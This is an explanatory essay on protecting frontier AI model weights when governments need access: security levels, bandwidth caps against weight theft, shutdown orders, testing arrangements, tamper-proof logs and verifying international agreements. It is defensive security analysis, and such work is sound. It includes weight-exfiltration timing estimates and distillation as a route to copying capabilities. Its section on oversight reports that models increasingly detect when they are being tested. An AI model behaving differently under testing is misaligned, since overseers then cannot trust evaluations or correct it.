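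| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (a plausible claim, not a probable one) |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, describes the attacker at the top of the scale as having the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, several years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from the main AI developers.

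No company had reached SL3 by September 2024, according to Belfield. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3.

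These are second-hand accounts of anonymous sources, but they fit what one of the companies has said about itself. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop most attackers, but not "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" (quoted in *AI companies aren't planning to secure*). The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts go further and think nobody can currently use commercial security products to defend an internet-connected system against a state.

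A capable intelligence service could therefore probably get into these facilities today even without a government link, much as Salt Typhoon got into phone networks through old flaws and stolen passwords. At SL3, a link would mostly affect how much the intruders could take and how quietly they could take it.

A permanent line to a government agency would become more important as the developer's other defences improved. Under the draft SL5 standard, the network used to develop and run the most sensitive models has no outside connections, so this line would be the only one, and every serious attacker would study it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A law that required a permanent outside connection would rule out the isolated network in the draft standard.

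### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, for a total of 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second could copy the weights out in about 27 minutes. If the facility limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit (1 million bits) a second, the same copy would take about 185 days.

| Total outbound limit | Time to copy 2 trillion bytes |
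|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | About 5 years |

A limit like this protects weights because they are large. It would not protect a wiretap target list, since 10,000 phone numbers would get through the 1-megabit limit in about a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the method of attack doesn't matter, because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

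Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit around "weight enclaves", isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that use them. They treat the limit as a last line of defence that should hold even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft. It wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the draft standard also has strict rules for entry.

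A limit of 1 megabit a second would still be too high. The intruders in Athens went undetected for about 209 days, from the first installation to the day Vodafone isolated the code. Copying the weights at that limit would take 185 days, so intruders who stayed hidden as long in an AI facility could finish about three weeks before they were discovered. The intruders at Juniper went undetected for more than three years, and to prevent a full copy in three years, the limit would have to be about 0.17 megabits a second. Compression can also make the weights smaller (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026), so a developer should set the limit lower still to leave a margin.

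However, these calculations assume that the thief can use the whole allowance. In practice, legitimate traffic would use some of it, and somebody would probably notice if a model's answers slowed down for months.

A limit of one megabit a second allows about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, enough for roughly 400 people to receive 50 words a second each. That would be ample for most government testing teams but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. Strict limits are therefore most practical for models that a developer has not released. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing a model's answers so that the limit can be lower, and setting the strictest limits for the most capable models.

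The government might require its own 10-gigabit connection and exempt it from the limit, perhaps because officials don't want the developer's equipment to slow down or inspect their work. An intruder who could reach both the weights and that connection could again copy the weights in 27 minutes, however strict the limit was elsewhere. Smaller exemptions add up too. Ten agencies with a 1-megabit line each would reduce the copying time to less than three weeks, so the limit has to apply to the combined capacity of all connections.

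Officials who only send a model questions and read its answers can work within such a limit. If they need a far faster connection, it will be fast enough to carry the weights, whatever its purpose.

### Five kinds of access, judged by the cases

The table lists five kinds of access, with the riskiest first.

| Access | Closest precedent | What an intruder could get | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
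| Permanent remote link | Athens; Salt Typhoon | The weights, if the link is fast enough | Connect for one session, then unplug |
| Copy held by an agency | FBI, 2026 | The weights | Test at the developer's site instead |
| Shutdown command | Forged legal orders | The power to interrupt a service | A verified order that the developer's staff carry out |
| Query-only testing | Stolen police accounts | Use of the model | Named accounts that expire, with query limits |
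| Supervised inspection on site | The visitor's badge in Athens | What a visitor can learn or plant | Escorts, no personal devices, lasting records |

**A permanent remote link** would repeat the arrangement that failed in the phone networks. Intruders would have years to look for a way in from either end. Salt Typhoon moved from carrier to carrier through connections the carriers trusted, and an intruder in an agency's network could move into an AI facility in the same way. Encrypting the line would not stop this, because the intruder would already be at one end.

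If officials have to work remotely, the developer can plug in a cable for the session and unplug it afterwards. It could also give them an office on its secure network, though this would be more expensive. The draft SL5 standard allows remote offices if they meet the same rules as the main site and each line between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. A government office built to that standard would be no weaker than the developer's own, and the weights would stay in their enclave.

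**A copy held by an agency** is not covered by the developer's limits. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at four sites, each with an independent 1% chance of theft each year. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one agency also holds a copy at an equally secure site, the chance rises to 4.9%. If three governments each hold one at such a site, it rises to 6.8%. A single agency copy with a 5% annual risk would raise it from 3.9% to 8.7%. These percentages are invented, but any additional copy adds some risk, even if it is the best protected.

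An agency might protect a copy of the weights well. The FBI system breached in February 2026 was unclassified, and a classified network could be safer than a company at SL3. A government that wants to run a model on its own secrets, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do at Los Alamos, may have to accept the risk of holding a copy. A government that only wants to test the model can do so on the developer's machines.

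**A shutdown command** doesn't have to expose the weights, but an intruder who could send one might still do a lot of damage by switching off a model that hospitals or companies depended on. Forgery is the simplest attack, and a forged legal order was enough to take Kodex's portal for police requests offline. A government should therefore sign its orders digitally, and the developer's staff should confirm them by calling a number they already have.

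The staff should also be the ones to stop the model. A switch that officials could operate remotely would save a few minutes, but it would be a permanent connection that intruders could hijack. If a government insisted on one, hardware that lets data travel only into the facility could at least keep the weights from leaving through it.

Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes sabotage harder but may delay the response to an emergency. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, is that organisations should consider this risk when safety may depend on an immediate response. One solution would be to let a single employee pause the model for an hour on a signed order, and to require a second person to extend the pause or end it early. A false alarm would then stop the model for an hour, and staff could respond to a real emergency without waiting for a second signature.

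**Query-only testing** keeps the weights inside the facility, so its main danger is the misuse of a login. An outsider could take over a tester's account, as hackers did with police accounts, and use an unreleased model, perhaps in a version without its usual safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and security researchers. A login stolen from any of these groups could be equally useful to a thief, so they all need the same checks.

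A thief could also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses the defences companies have built around their weights. A bandwidth limit would not prevent it, since a thief could still collect an enormous amount of text at 1 megabit a second. Developers can limit the number of queries from each account, close accounts when a test ends, and look for queries unrelated to the test.

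**Supervised inspection on site** is the best choice when officials need to study a model's internal workings or retrain it. Only their findings have to leave the building. The draft SL5 standard already describes how to handle visitors. Nobody may bring in wireless devices. Only employees with the highest internal clearance may enter the secure area unescorted, and at least two must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a constant escort, and staff log everything they do. Vodafone, by contrast, destroyed its visitor books after six months.

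Inspectors can still remember what they see. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warns that the techniques behind a model can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. A developer can lock weights in one place, but it can't lock up what its researchers know. Inspectors should therefore see only the parts of the work they have come to check. Developers also have some reason to worry about officials who later take jobs with competitors.

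### Approvals, records and a meter on the cable

CALEA requires a carrier's employee to switch on each tap. Each session with access to weights should require approval from two people, one at the developer and one at the agency. Neither a hijacked government account nor a corrupt employee would then be enough to open a session. The draft SL5 standard suggests enforcing this with cryptography that splits a secret between the two approvers, so that neither can proceed alone.

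An intruder must not be able to skip the approval. The Athens intruders bypassed such controls by taking over the exchange's software. A cable that somebody has to plug in is harder to bypass remotely.

Vodafone soon deleted its logs, and Salt Typhoon erased logs at the carriers. An AI facility should send each log entry immediately to a separate machine that can add records but not change or delete them. The developer and the agency should each keep a copy. The agency's copy would also protect the government from a developer who wanted to hide what a test had found.

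Finally, someone has to compare what the agency was allowed to do with what happened. The rogue code in Athens kept its taps out of the exchange's registry, which would probably have defeated this check. The evidence of what happened therefore has to come from equipment the intruder doesn't control, such as a separate meter that counts the data on the cable.

Suppose an agency has permission to ask a model 50,000 questions in March, and the answers average 2,000 characters. About 100 megabytes should leave the facility. If the meter shows 2 gigabytes, something else went out. A thief could avoid detection by replacing the answers with stolen data, but at 100 megabytes a month, copying 2 trillion bytes would take more than 1,600 years.

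### What governments bring

Few organisations other than governments can help a company against a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to set priorities for AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI as most important, followed by better sharing of threat information. The researchers also want governments to give developers classified intelligence about attackers. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but the case for sharing intelligence doesn't depend on who makes it, because an agency that spies on foreign hackers may learn of a planned attack before the target could.

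Governments have started to provide some of this. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were systematically using distillation to extract the abilities of American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Companies are also acquiring the expertise themselves. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

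Companies may need government help to reach the highest levels of protection. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough to keep out a foreign agent, and note that government contractors can use better encryption devices than other companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of the strictest measures for protecting know-how may be impossible without the government.

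The government can provide almost all of this help without any access to the weights. An agency can pass on a list of suspicious internet addresses, vet an employee or supply an encryption device. The main exception is investigating a break-in, when officials may want the company's logs. A developer and an agency could avoid a dispute like the one between Google and the FBI by agreeing in advance on what investigators may copy.

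Oversight depends more heavily on access to the models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that tests before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested. Most risk management is still voluntary. A government that can't examine a model has to rely on the account of a developer with money at stake. Questioning the model may also not be enough if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Belfield thought independent testers would need "structured access to the model, and perhaps the weights themselves".

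This is a good reason to let officials work with the weights, but not to send them a copy. Testers who run their own experiments at the developer's site can learn nearly as much as in their own laboratory. They lose some independence, since the developer could in principle show them the wrong model or interfere with the experiment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technical remedy called a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. It could show that the model being tested is the one the developer uses, without revealing the weights to the testers or the test questions to the developer. However, the paper warns that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

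### Verifying international agreements

Foreign access matters most if countries agree to limit AI and don't trust each other to comply. Scher and Thiergart considered how the United States and China, for example, might each check where the other's AI chips are, whether it is using them for a forbidden training run, and whether its test results are genuine. Belfield proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which would eventually audit data centres. A rule against all foreign access would make such agreements almost impossible to verify.

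The inspectors might work for the kind of state that SL5 is meant to keep out, but they could answer many of their questions without going near the weights. They can find out whether chips have moved by counting them and installing cameras, and whether a group of chips is taking part in a large training run by checking the cables.

Scher and Thiergart describe one arrangement in which 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer questions in text, which requires exchanging very little data, but it could not usefully join a larger training run, because training across many data centres requires the chips to exchange huge amounts. The slow connection would also make it hard to steal the weights, so the same hardware could serve both the inspectors and the developer's security team.

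When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, many of the more advanced verification methods still needed years of research. They pointed out that more access could often make up for immature technology, so a country that wanted an agreement soon could admit more inspectors. Better technology would let countries verify an agreement with less access.

Some of that technology would itself be standing access. Scher and Thiergart thought a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip was one promising option. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which contains weights when the chip is running a model, and check that the chip was doing what its owner had declared. The design is supposed to keep the snapshots secret, but anyone who could change the processor's software, as Juniper's intruders changed a firewall's, might be able to read the weights. Both countries would need to inspect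 that software and every update to it, and neither should be able to install an update alone.
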